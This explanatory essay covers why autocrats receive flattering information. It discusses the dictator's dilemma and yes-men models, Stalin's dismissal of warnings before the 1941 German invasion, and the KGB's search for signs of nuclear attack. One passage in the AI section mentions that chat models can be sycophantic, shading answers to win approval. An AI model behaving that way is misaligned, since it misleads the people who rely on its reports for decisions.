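# Why autocrats are told what they want to hear, and whether AI could tell them otherwise

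## Why subordinates hide bad news, and the idea that AI could supply it

Autocratic rulers often make large decisions, including decisions to go to war, with worse information than their own officials have. Some officials know that a plan will fail or that the population is angry, but keep quiet because the ruler can dismiss, imprison or kill anyone who tells him, and promotes people who agree with him. Writers on tyranny have noted this since Xenophon in ancient Greece. A newer question is whether AI systems, which can read and summarise large numbers of reports and have no careers to lose, could tell a ruler what his officials will not.

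Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist leader of Romania, found out in public how unpopular he was. In late 1989 he walked onto a balcony in central Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara. He had reason to expect applause. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and in August 1968 tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square when he denounced the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) retells the episode and describes him as "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity".

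The *courtier problem* is the distortion of information by subordinates whose career, freedom or life depends on the ruler's favour. Some version of it exists in most hierarchies. It should be worst in a *personalist regime*, an autocracy in which one person controls appointments and policy and no institution can overrule him, because an official who loses the ruler's favour has nobody else to appeal to. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that people who want to earn or keep privileges in such a system know that pleasing their superiors is the quickest way, so the ruler can never fully trust the good news they bring.

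### The dictator's dilemma

Fear also cuts a ruler off from the wider population. The more people fear him, the less he can learn about what they think and know, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the *dictator's dilemma*. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of Wintrobe's book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, uses the Roman emperor Nero as an illustration. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did, and the Greek cities that held musical contests took to sending him every available prize. Some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded him loudly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Once he commanded applause, it no longer showed him whether he played well.

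Timur Kuran, another economist, called the behaviour of such audiences *preference falsification*. People misstate their views in public because stating them honestly would harm them in some way. Wintrobe concluded from this, paradoxically, that the more powerful a dictator becomes, the more reason he has to be afraid. Wintrobe's later summary of his theory (2001) starts from this insecurity, which he thought every dictator necessarily feels about the real extent of his support.

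Whether the conclusion follows is less clear than it looks. Gehlbach and colleagues tested it with a formal game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular, and both begin by putting the probability at *p*. Both then observe a public signal of his standing. If the ruler is popular, the signal always shows support. If he is unpopular it may show support anyway, with probability *q*, and *q* rises with the repressiveness of the regime because frightened people fake approval. After a show of support, both sides therefore put the probability that the ruler is popular at

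*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

As a made-up example, suppose *p* is 30%. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler draws a friendly crowd only 10% of the time, a friendly crowd raises the estimated probability that he is popular to 81%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler draws one 90% of the time, the same crowd raises it only to 32%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

He must then decide whether to call out his security forces. In the model this always saves him, at a cost that falls as the state becomes more repressive, because the forces are already on the payroll. If he holds back, he loses power only when he is unpopular and the opposition challenges him. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler who represses little has no dilemma after a show of support, because the opposition believes it and does not challenge him. A very repressive ruler calls out his forces regardless,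 possibly against a threat that does not exist. If the ruler's popularity was doubtful to begin with, then at some moderate levels of repression he gambles that the support is genuine and the opposition gambles that it is not. They interpret Ceauşescu's fall as the loss of that kind of gamble. Elections with some real competition can ease the dilemma, because a win persuades the opposition not to challenge even though some wins are due to fraud.

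Repression destroys information but also gives the ruler a partial substitute for it, which is force, so a more repressive ruler is not necessarily less secure. Force works against a crowd at home, but it helps much less when the ruler needs to know whether a foreign army will fight or whether his own tanks will run, because for that he depends on reports.

### From the field officer to the ruler

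Suppose a ruler is thinking of attacking a neighbouring state and an intelligence officer is working there under cover. Somebody could ask the officer an open question, such as "Will their army fight?" But if the question is "Which of their generals will come over to us?", it presupposes that some of them will, and a conscientious officer will come back with names. This is *framing failure*, in which the ruler's question already contains the answer, so honest collectors return evidence for it. It can happen without anyone in the chain lying or even noticing that something has gone wrong.

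The officer then collects information from people he chooses, who decide what to tell him. An exile who hopes to govern the country after an invasion has a strong reason to describe its army as weak. An officer who depends on such sources may never learn the truth, in which case he has nothing to hide.

Suppose he does learn it, and finds that the army is in good order. He can still leave out of his report a regiment he saw training well, or call the mood of the troops "mixed" when he found it hostile. Analysts at headquarters combine his report with others, and can give most weight to the ones that fit what everybody knows the leadership believes. Somebody then cuts their paper to one page for the ruler, and a warning that took up a chapter becomes a subordinate clause. In a *reporting failure*, people lower down know the truth, but they or their superiors withhold, soften or alter it before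 it reaches the ruler. This can happen in the reporting, the analysis or the presentation, and each official may make a change so small that he would not call it dishonest.

*Reception failure* occurs when the truth reaches the ruler and he rejects it, perhaps because he thinks the author is a coward, a fool, or a dupe of the enemy. It tends to cause reporting failure later, since officials who see a colleague suffer for an accurate warning are likely to withhold their own.

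Telling these failures apart in a historical case requires evidence of both what the officials knew and what the ruler saw. If an archive is full of accurate field reports, the ruler may have ignored them or never received them. The right remedy also depends on which failure occurred. A more honest analyst can repair a reporting failure, but he helps with a framing failure only if he is willing to challenge the question he was given. A ruler determined to reject warnings can reject the analyst's too.

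### Yes men without fear

Fear is enough to produce all this, but it isn't necessary. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, derives the wish to conform in ordinary firms from how a superior has to reward effort.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes a boss who wants to know some quantity. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. He would like to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn more about the true quantity than these two estimates reveal, so he can only judge the employee by how close their estimates are. This method has some merit because the boss's estimate contains some truth, so an employee who knows the truth well will usually come closer to the boss's estimate than one who has guessed.

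The problem arises when the employee can find out what the boss thinks. His pay then depends on predicting the boss's estimate, so a hint about that estimate may help him more than another month of research.

An example, again with invented figures, shows how large the effect can be. An analyst's own study suggests that a military campaign will last 100 days, and he hears a rumour that his superior expects 10. Suppose that all errors follow a bell curve, that the superior's estimate has four times the error variance of the study, that the rumour reports that estimate with an error variance equal to the study's, and that the analyst has no other information. His best estimate of the campaign's length gives five-sixths of the weight to the study and one-sixth to the rumour, which makes 85 days. His best guess at the superior's number reverses those weights, which makes 25. If his reward depends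 on agreement, he writes 25. His superior, who privately expected 10, concludes that careful research roughly supports his view. Because the study accounts for only a sixth of what the analyst writes, he has little reason to do the next one well.

The firm in Prendergast's model therefore has to choose between effort and honesty. It may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest. Their desire to conform is also likely to lead the firm to centralise decisions more than it otherwise would. If the same holds for government, a ruler surrounded by yes men would make more decisions by himself, based on reports that partly reflect his own opinions.

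Economists disagree about how avoidable the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that Prendergast's trade-off disappears under an optimal "integrity contract", which gets the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, a firm with yes men could solve the problem by writing a better contract. This probably helps little in a personalist regime, where no court can hold the ruler to his promises. A ruler could in principle promise to reward the official whose forecast of a war came true, since he will eventually learn who was right, unlike the boss in Prendergast's model. But Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, point out that a personalist dictator can carry out punishments only if he survives, which limits any incentives he sets up. The same presumably applies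 to rewards, so an official who foresees disaster has little reason to count on being rewarded for saying so.

The post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection, which is that real bosses with yes men around them typically announce what they think, whereas a sensible boss in Prendergast's model hides his opinion until the last possible moment and discourages his employees from comparing notes. The post suggests that such bosses either want to display dominance or have superiors who will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The first explanation fits a personalist ruler well, and the second fits the ministers and generals under him, who need their departments to appear united behind whatever they have told him.

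Competition among officials may not stop them from telling a ruler what he wants to hear. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for rank by making investment decisions based on private information. The contest itself can turn them into yes men, whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. Two intelligence agencies competing for the attention of a ruler who already has a view are in a comparable position.

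The ruler also chooses who advises him. Egorov and Sonin describe a trade-off between loyalty and competence. An able adviser is better at distinguishing among potential plotters, which makes him riskier to employ. Rulers, and weak ones in particular, therefore settle for mediocre but loyal subordinates. Such a ruler loses information even before anyone distorts a report, because his advisers miss things that abler ones would have found out.

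Over time these pressures can reinforce one another. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models this cycle. Repression lowers the immediate threat to the dictator but raises what he stands to lose later, so he values loyalty over competence, which makes wrong decisions more likely. A dictator can end up in an "informational bubble" this way even if he acts rationally.

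A mathematical model from 2023 describes the decline. It assumes that the dictator pursues a goal using only what his advisers report, that their deception never decreases, and that it changes with the difficulties the country faces. In the model, the dictator governs effectively for a few months to a year. Instability follows, then many years of deterioration, with deception growing as he loses control. The author claims to derive parameters that hold for all dictators. That claim deserves caution, because assuming that deception never decreases rules out recovery. No ruler in the model can dismiss his flatterers or start listening after a defeat. The model does show that a regime can perform well for some time on bad information, so early success is weak evidence that the reports are true.

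### What a filtered all-clear is worth

The cost of shaded reports is easy to underestimate, and a simple calculation (an illustration, not data from any regime) makes it visible. A ruler considers plans of a kind that fail 30% of the time. His analyst detects a coming failure in 90% of the cases where there is one, and raises a false alarm over 10% of the sound plans. Compare an analyst who always reports what he finds with one who passes on bad news one time in ten and otherwise gives the all-clear. Out of 1,000 plans:

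| | Honest analyst | Analyst who passes on one warning in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plan will fail, ruler receives a warning | 270 | 27 |
| Plan will fail, ruler receives an all-clear | 30 | 273 |
| Plan is sound, ruler receives a warning | 70 | 7 |
| Plan is sound, ruler receives an all-clear | 630 | 693 |
| Risk of failure after an all-clear | about 4.5% | about 28% |

The two analysts know the same things. An all-clear from the honest one lowers the risk from 30% to about 4.5%, while an all-clear from the timid one lowers it only to about 28%. A ruler who trusts the timid analyst will believe the risk is about 4.5% and accept gambles he would have refused if he had known the odds.

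A ruler who knows that his analyst is afraid can avoid the false belief by discounting the all-clear and keeping his estimate at 28%. (The ruler in the game that Gehlbach and colleagues describe reasons this way about cheering crowds.) But 28% is close to where his estimate started, so he has paid for an intelligence service and learned almost nothing from it.

With either analyst, about 79% of the plans that draw a warning go on to fail, though the timid analyst gives only a tenth as many warnings as the honest one. A ruler who dismisses an occasional warning because everyone else is content discards the most informative reports he gets.

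This can happen even if no single official is very timid. If a warning must pass through three offices and each forwards half of the warnings it receives, one in eight reaches the ruler, and the risk after an all-clear is again about 28%. The ruler also can't learn much from agreement among advisers. Suppose five analysts, whose errors and omissions are independent, each pass on one warning in ten. If all five approve the plan, the risk is still about 22%, but a ruler who took them at their word would put it below one in 100,000.

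### A machine with no career to lose

An *unflattering channel* is a source that reports what it finds to the ruler whether or not he will like it. The hope is that AI could be one, since a program has no career to lose and no family to protect. In the example above, software that matched the analyst's accuracy and forwarded every warning would bring the risk after an all-clear back to 4.5%, provided its output reached the ruler intact.

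Researchers have expressed this hope mostly about surveillance and repression, and much less about advice. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts suggested that AI might ease the principal-agent problem in surveillance, which arises because a government has to rely on people whose interests differ from its own. A machine could produce the information instead. Roberts added that this is only part of the story, because citizens adapt to whatever they learn the government is watching.

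The best-known phrase for the idea is broader than the claim behind it. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, writes that AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" for autocratic leaders, but he is referring to the loyalty of the people who would otherwise carry out repression such as surveillance and censorship. It does not follow that an AI system would give a ruler candid advice about a war. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point to Feldstein's in an essay that Truex quotes, arguing that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders and that there are limits to what people will do. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, answers that seeing what people do is not the same as enforcing orders, and that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. All three are concerned with whether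 subordinates carry out a ruler's orders, whereas the courtier problem concerns the information they pass up to the ruler. A regime could use AI to improve one without improving the other. Roberts's suggestion comes closer to the courtier problem, since surveillance is one way a ruler learns things.

The main doubt is that the people who build and run the machine do have careers to lose. Jennifer Pan, a scholar of political communication whom Truex interviewed alongside Roberts, notes that Chinese regulation requires every model on the domestic market to censor its output, and that the companies have complied. A developer under these rules is in much the same position as the field officer with an unwelcome report. Officials would still choose which documents to feed into the system and how to word the question, and one of them would probably carry the answer to the ruler.

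Other doubts concern the AI itself. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI makes dictators more dangerous and distorts their decisions. Eddie Yang argues, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that repression depletes the *training data*, the records from which an AI system learns. Prendergast's model suggests another doubt, because its employees shade their estimates to earn a reward for agreement, not out of fear. An AI that learns from rewards for agreement could do the same, and chat models have shown this tendency, called *sycophancy*, towards their ordinary users.

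## Stalin and the warnings of a German attack, 1940–1941

Joseph Stalin had well-placed spies in Berlin and Tokyo in 1941, and the German invasion still surprised him. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. Hitler began preparing to break it in the summer of 1940, and on 18 December he signed Directive 21, the plan for Operation Barbarossa. After the invasion began early on 22 June 1941, German units encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers, and the Luftwaffe destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Soviet intelligence officers remembered the shock for decades, and it influenced their later search for signs of a nuclear attack.

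Much of the evidence about what Stalin read comes from collections of Soviet documents published after the Soviet collapse. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, used them in *What Stalin Knew* (2005) to argue that Soviet agents gave Stalin ample warning and that he refused to believe them. Historians who disagree think the reports look clear mainly because modern readers know what happened next.

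### Proskurov and Golikov

In *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Lost Chance*), the Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov counts at least five Soviet bodies that collected information abroad. The two that matter most here are military intelligence and the foreign intelligence arm of the security service.

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer, ran military intelligence from 1939 and insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940. Murphy links the dismissal to Proskurov's assessment the day before that Germany was not going to invade Britain. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since Murphy also describes how the leadership had made Proskurov a scapegoat for the war against Finland the previous winter.

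The regime shot him in October 1941, four months into the war, after accusing him of belonging to a military conspiracy. Officers writing reports that spring could not have known he would be shot, but they knew he had lost his post, and they remembered what had happened to their colleagues in 1938. Short accounts tend to run his dismissal and his death together. Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew* (2005), a review of Murphy's book, puts his defiance of Stalin and his execution in the same clause.

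His successor was General Filipp Golikov. Donald Steury of the CIA's history staff, in a 2006 review of Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, summarizes Murphy's findings that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions, and that he prospered. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, a more critical review of the book from the same year, adds that Golikov dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. A reader who first sees a report labeled as disinformation has a reason to discount all of it, including details he could have checked.

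Golikov's best-known assessment, which the Russian Presidential Library's document list *March* dates to 20 March 1941, described three variants of a German attack on the Soviet Union. Even Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, which considers the pre-war intelligence unreliable, accepts that one of them was correct. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He thought the rumours and documents that pointed to war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

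Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, complained in his memoirs that these conclusions cancelled the value of the facts above them. Zhukov had his own part in the disaster to explain, and Roberts (2014), in *An Autobiographical Pact*, shows that Soviet censors seriously compromised the memoirs before publication. But the report survives, so the case against Golikov does not depend on Zhukov's memoirs.

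It is harder to establish whether Golikov believed what he wrote. According to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he either accepted Stalin's view or at least pandered to it. An analyst like the one in Prendergast's model, who leans towards what he knows his superior thinks, would have written much the same text.

### What the agents reported

Eleven days after Hitler signed Directive 21, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March 1941. Moscow asked for clearer information. On 4 January the attaché replied that the report was based on a secret order by Hitler, not on rumour, although his source had not seen the document. The source also said that the Germans expected to defeat Britain in the spring, which would free them to act in the east.

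Meltyukhov calls this warning, the most important early one, a major success but lists its errors. Directive 21 gave 15 May as the approximate date for completing preparations and called for crushing the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over. But the warning gave a false date and supported Stalin's belief that Hitler would deal with Britain first.

More warnings arrived during the spring. Greenspan, writing for History.com, mentions an undercover source in Berlin who reported that Germany had definitely decided on war with Russia that year, and a German commander in Bucharest who took the coming clash for granted. Captured saboteurs told border guards similar things, and railway workers watched German troops moving east. Murphy, quoted by HistoryNet, writes that "even Stalin's most sycophantic collaborators" had trouble suppressing the warnings.

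Richard Sorge, the Soviet agent in Tokyo, is the most famous of these sources. Global Village Space credits him with reporting in May that Germany would concentrate 150 divisions for the invasion and begin it between 20 and 22 June. Meltyukhov, however, finds many inaccurate and contradictory statements in Sorge's published telegrams. He points out that Sorge got his information from the German embassy and so unknowingly passed on German disinformation.

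Pavel Fitin headed the security service's foreign intelligence from 1939 to 1946. According to his 1970 memoir, published in English as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), his directorate sent all its material on German preparations to military intelligence, and also sent the most important reports to Stalin, the foreign minister Molotov and Marshal Voroshilov. Golikov could slant his own service's reports, but he could not stop those that Fitin sent directly to Stalin.

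Steury writes that Stalin received, "by one count", 87 separate and credible warnings during 1940–41, but does not say who counted them. Defense Media Network, which repeats the figure, includes Sorge, Churchill, Roosevelt and a German deserter among the sources. The figure therefore combines messages of very unequal weight that correctly pointed to an attack. Several may come from the same conversation in Berlin, and whoever judged them credible probably did so knowing that Germany attacked on 22 June. The figure also leaves out the reassurances and wrong predictions, without which nobody can work out how the evidence looked in May 1941. History News Network reports a count by the Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan that has the same weakness. He counts 47 occasions in the last ten days before the attack when Soviet intelligence named the date exactly or almost exactly.

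### The last week

On 16 June Fitin's officers in Berlin sent an urgent message from Harro Schulze-Boysen, a Luftwaffe officer in the German Air Ministry who was working against the Nazis. Fitin wrote 29 years later that the message said Hitler had made the final decision to attack on 22 June, though hindsight may have made the date more exact than it originally was. On 17 June Stalin summoned Fitin and Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of the security service, to the Kremlin.

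Stalin asked Fitin what kind of man the source of the report was. Fitin told him that the man was well informed and ideologically close to the Soviet Union, and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause, Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson describes a note that Stalin wrote on an agent's report, very probably this one, about a week before the war. Stalin called the agent a disinformer and gave orders about him in obscene language. For this report, at least, there is little doubt that the warning failed because Stalin rejected it after reading it and questioning the people who had sent it.

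Other warnings are harder to trace to Stalin himself. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists a telegram from Sofia, dated 20 June, that gave 21 or 22 June as the day of the attack, and another from Tokyo on the inevitability of war. These catalogue entries prove that the telegrams reached Moscow, but not that Stalin saw them.

On the evening of 21 June a German soldier, Alfred Liskow, swam across the river Bug and told Soviet border guards that the attack would begin at dawn. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* quotes Zhukov's recollection that Stalin, hours before the invasion, "immediately agreed to put the troops on alert". When border guards radioed that the Germans were firing on them, some headquarters replied, according to Defense Media Network, "You must be insane. And why is your signal not in code?"

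### The case for doubting the warnings

Stalin reasoned that Britain wanted a war between Germany and the Soviet Union above all else, and Weapons and Warfare notes that he was right. He therefore gave little weight to warnings from Churchill, who had a motive to send them whether or not they were true. The British were reading German codes but could not tell Stalin so without risking the secret, so their best evidence reached him as unsupported claims. He also discounted newspaper stories about a coming attack, because he planted stories himself and assumed that other governments did the same.

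Steury writes that once Stalin was sure of a conspiracy to deceive him, the slightest ambiguity or ulterior motive confirmed his belief in it. Further warnings then became more evidence of the plot, and it is hard to see what an honest agent could have sent that would have changed his mind.

Germany was short of raw materials and was buying them from the Soviet Union, so Stalin concluded that Hitler needed larger deliveries and would not cut them off by invading. But a country that is short of oil and grain can also decide to seize them. The German planners expected to destroy the Red Army in about five months, after which, according to Weapons and Warfare, Germany would be free to take the economic prizes. There was also a sign that the trade was faltering. The Presidential Library lists a message of 13 June in which Anastas Mikoyan, the foreign trade commissar, told Stalin that Germany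 would not send tankers to collect oil, which was unusual for a country that badly needed it.

German deception gave Stalin an innocent explanation for the millions of soldiers gathering near his border. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler told Stalin that he was moving the troops east to keep them out of range of British bombers and to hide his preparations for invading Britain. In the second, dated 14 May 1941, Hitler gave his word of honour as head of state that he would not attack. According to Publishers Weekly, Hitler also warned that rogue German units might invade against his wishes. If Stalin believed this, he had a reason not to return fire even after German troops started shooting.

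The letters may not be genuine. They supposedly belong to a longer correspondence that has not survived, and HistoryNet complains that Murphy's cursory treatment of them raises more questions than it answers, though Steury thinks they are difficult to dismiss. Their authenticity matters little, because the rest of the extensive deception campaign offered the same explanation. While Stalin accepted that explanation, reports of more divisions arriving in Poland gave him almost no evidence of a planned attack, since he would have expected those divisions either way.

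Meltyukhov argues that the intelligence as a whole looks better than it was because editors have mostly published documents that later events confirmed. Among the errors he cites is a military intelligence estimate from the end of 1938 that the German army had 7,300 tanks, when in September 1939 it had 3,474. The services also contradicted one another. Anderson describes warnings of a June attack lying next to papers in which military intelligence called such warnings a British provocation.

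### What a missed date is worth

By mid-June, several predicted dates had passed without an attack, including March, 15 May and 15 June. Weapons and Warfare says that only two predictions remained, 21 or 22 June and 22–25 June, and that Stalin was nearly "home free for another year".

A sensible person becomes less confident that an attack is coming as predicted dates pass without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that Stalin starts by giving an attack in 1941 a probability of 50%. If Hitler is planning one, each predicted date has a 60% chance of passing quietly, because the agent may have misheard or the army may have postponed. If Hitler is bluffing, every date passes quietly. One missed date then lowers the probability of an attack to 37.5%, and four lower it to about 11%. If a ruler never adjusted in this way, anyone could mislead him by inventing a date.

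But the drop to 11% assumes that the four misses are independent, and some of the misses in 1941 probably had a common cause. According to *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949), Hitler agreed in December 1940 that the offensive should begin on 15 May. An agent who reported that date had therefore reported a real plan, which Hitler later postponed. If four agents report the same plan and Hitler then changes it, their four misses should count as one, and the probability in the example should stay at 37.5%.

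The season also mattered, because an army that hoped to beat the Soviet Union in one campaign had to start early enough to finish before winter. If there is again a 50% chance that a plan exists, and a planned attack is equally likely to fall in any of ten weeks, the chance of an attack in the first week is 5%. After seven weeks without an attack, the probability that a plan exists has fallen to 23%, but only three weeks remain, so the chance of an attack in the coming week has risen to nearly 8%. By the same logic, Stalin could reasonably have been less worried in mid-June about an attack that year, but he should have been more worried about one in the next few days.

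Even a small risk of invasion would have justified simple precautions. Stalin objected that precautions were themselves risky, because Hitler might treat them as a provocation. That was a serious argument against mobilising the army, but a much weaker one against dispersing and hiding aircraft, which threatens nobody. Stalin let German planes fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory, and the Presidential Library lists a decree on camouflaging airfields dated 20 June, two days before the invasion. Earlier predictions of an attack that didn't happen can explain why he doubted a particular warning, but not why he did so little to prepare in case he was wrong.

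### How far the fault was Stalin's

Murphy's critics have shown that he makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Steury says he accepts too readily that everything pointed to an attack, when some things, such as German troop movements in July 1940, need not have. HistoryNet wanted more thorough research. Meltyukhov goes further, arguing that Soviet intelligence never gave the leadership an unambiguous answer about German intentions.

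Meltyukhov's larger thesis is that Stalin was preparing his own attack and could have launched it from mid-July. Most historians, including Gabriel Gorodetsky (1989), reject this. The German ambassador in Moscow, whose dispatches appear in an *Analytical List of Documents*, believed in May 1941 that Stalin had taken over as head of government to avert a war with Germany. Meltyukhov's warning about selective publication is sound whether or not his thesis is right, but it weakens the claim that the truth was obvious much more than the claim that Stalin was told it.

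Steury concludes that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring the intelligence, which is nearly right. Golikov shaded military intelligence's reports, while Fitin and Merkulov defended the security service's to Stalin's face, and Stalin rejected the candid report anyway. Judging by this rough comparison, an honest man in Golikov's place would probably not have been enough to change the outcome. He might have helped, since Stalin could use military intelligence's talk of British provocation as a reason to disbelieve the security service, and would have found it harder to dismiss warnings from both. The main failure in June 1941 was Stalin's refusal to believe accurate reports, and military intelligence's shaded reports made that refusal easier. Stalin bore much of the blame for those too, because he had replaced Proskurov with Golikov and kept Golikov in the post.

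Hitler made a different kind of error that summer. His intelligence services badly underestimated the Red Army, and Meltyukhov says they mostly showed him material that agreed with his view of the Soviet Union as a colossus with feet of clay. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander Mannerheim that he would have thought anyone who claimed a state could start a war with 35,000 tanks was mad, but that he would have invaded even if he had known.

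Stalin's purges had damaged Soviet intelligence before the warnings began. Fitin recalled that in 1938 and 1939 Moscow summoned home almost all the heads of its foreign intelligence stations and "repressed" many of them. The Party drafted about 800 educated members into the security service as replacements, to work at home and abroad, and gave them six months' training. Many who went into foreign intelligence spoke foreign languages badly. Fitin was one of the new recruits, and he was running the foreign department seven months after he joined it.

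Soviet intelligence collection recovered surprisingly well. Fitin's service rebuilt about 40 stations abroad, and Weapons and Warfare judges from the published documents that Soviet sources were performing very well by 1941. Analysis was weaker. Meltyukhov blames the poor analytical staff in Moscow for letting so much German disinformation reach the Kremlin, and Stalin's questions about Schulze-Boysen suggest that he was doing the analysts' work himself.

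The purges also made officers less willing to press a point. On the way to see Stalin, Fitin worried that if something displeased him, any of them could end up in "quite an unenviable position". Stalin first asked whether Germany was really planning to attack. Neither man answered, because three days earlier the newspapers had carried an official statement that Germany was keeping to the pact. When Stalin asked about their source, they vouched for him, but after Stalin dismissed them they did not go back to argue. They telegraphed Berlin to have the report checked, and Germany invaded before a reply arrived.

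## The KGB's search for signs of nuclear attack and its computer model

Forty years after the German invasion, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, set out to make sure that no attack would surprise the Soviet Union again. On 25 March 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of officers that they must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. On 25 May, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev present, he called this the main objective of Soviet intelligence. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine.

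The programme had two parts. Officers abroad looked for signs of an attack. This search was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In Moscow, the KGB used a computer model to estimate whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to invite an attack. The model's name, VRYAN, adds the Russian word for "sudden". Many writers use either name for the whole programme, but here RYaN means the search and VRYAN means the model.

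Most of what outsiders know about VRYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board, a panel that advises the American president, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The public version has many passages blacked out. The main source on the field officers is Oleg Gordievsky, who joined the KGB's London station in June 1982 while secretly working for British intelligence, and escaped to Britain in 1985.

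### What Moscow told its officers to look for

Andropov set a deadline of November 1981 for a new "institute" inside the KGB to define the task and send out the first instructions. Its staff protested that they needed more time. According to the Board, some field officers blamed the arbitrary deadlines for how poorly conceived the instructions were.

On 17 February 1983, the KGB sent more urgent orders, which gave each station a permanent assignment "to Uncover NATO Preparations for a Nuclear Missile Attack". *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, reprints the orders in part. Andropov had by then succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader, so an officer who questioned the threat was now questioning the ruler's judgement.

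The assignment came with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, locate civil defence shelters, check how much blood the blood banks held and watch church leaders. The KGB also wanted to know about movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, and it told the London station to visit meatpacking plants and look for a mass slaughter of cattle.

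Parts of the KGB's search were sensible. The National Security Archive considers many of the indicators very poor, but thinks that watching missile depots, communications lines and the people who would order an attack might have revealed a real one. The KGB also sent its officers an accurate description of how NATO would probably go to war.

Other tasks had apparently not been checked with anyone who knew Britain. Moscow told the London station to monitor the price paid to blood donors, expecting it to rise before a war. But British donors are not paid, as Fischer points out.

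The KGB expert who briefed Gordievsky before his posting talked about recruiting well-placed agents but put most weight on things an officer could see for himself, such as lights burning late in government offices. Fischer infers that the KGB could no longer recruit such agents. This was a serious handicap, because a source inside a defence ministry could have reported that ministers were not discussing an attack, while an officer in the street could see only that the lights were on.

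### How accurate reports produced a false alarm

None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Gordievsky later told his debriefers how such reports reinforced the fears at headquarters. The Board gives enough detail to trace one of these reports, about a blood donor campaign, from beginning to end.

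The search began with Soviet leaders' fear that the United States might strike first. The KGB turned this fear into an order to uncover preparations for a strike, which assumed that such preparations existed. Planners in Moscow then worked out what a government would have to do before a nuclear war, such as collecting blood for the expected casualties. They seem to have given little weight to the fact that governments and hospitals also collect blood in peacetime.

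The London station then found a story about a local campaign for donors and reported it because it matched an item on the list. The report was true, but KGB stations customarily left out their specific sources, and London often left out the context too, so headquarters could not easily tell how ordinary the campaign was. In March 1984 the station sent a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, which its officers had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after listening to the BBC.

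Headquarters praised London's work and singled out the blood-donor report as especially interesting. Officers who doubted the exercise kept forwarding whatever they could find. The Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which worried them further.

This was a framing failure, because the way Moscow posed the question made ordinary events count as evidence of war, and nobody in London had to invent anything. There was also some reporting failure, since the station sent Moscow the facts but apparently not its officers' low opinion of them as evidence. But even if every officer had written "I do not believe this" on his cable, headquarters would still have been collecting only signs of war.

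Headquarters needed to know how often the same signs appear when nobody is planning an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 20 tasks has a 10% chance of turning up something unusual in a quiet fortnight. The chance that at least one does is then 88%. Over a year of peace, a single station would make 520 checks and find about 52 apparent warnings. An analyst in Moscow who saw only those 52 would have good reason to worry. If he also saw the 468 checks that found nothing, he would see that the year had been normal.

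The KGB took a step in this direction with its 1983 orders, which required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new. It had never before asked its stations to report that they had found nothing. But the London station often missed the deadline, and headquarters had to send reminders. Because headquarters praised stations that reported signs of war, officers with nothing to report had a reason to look for something.

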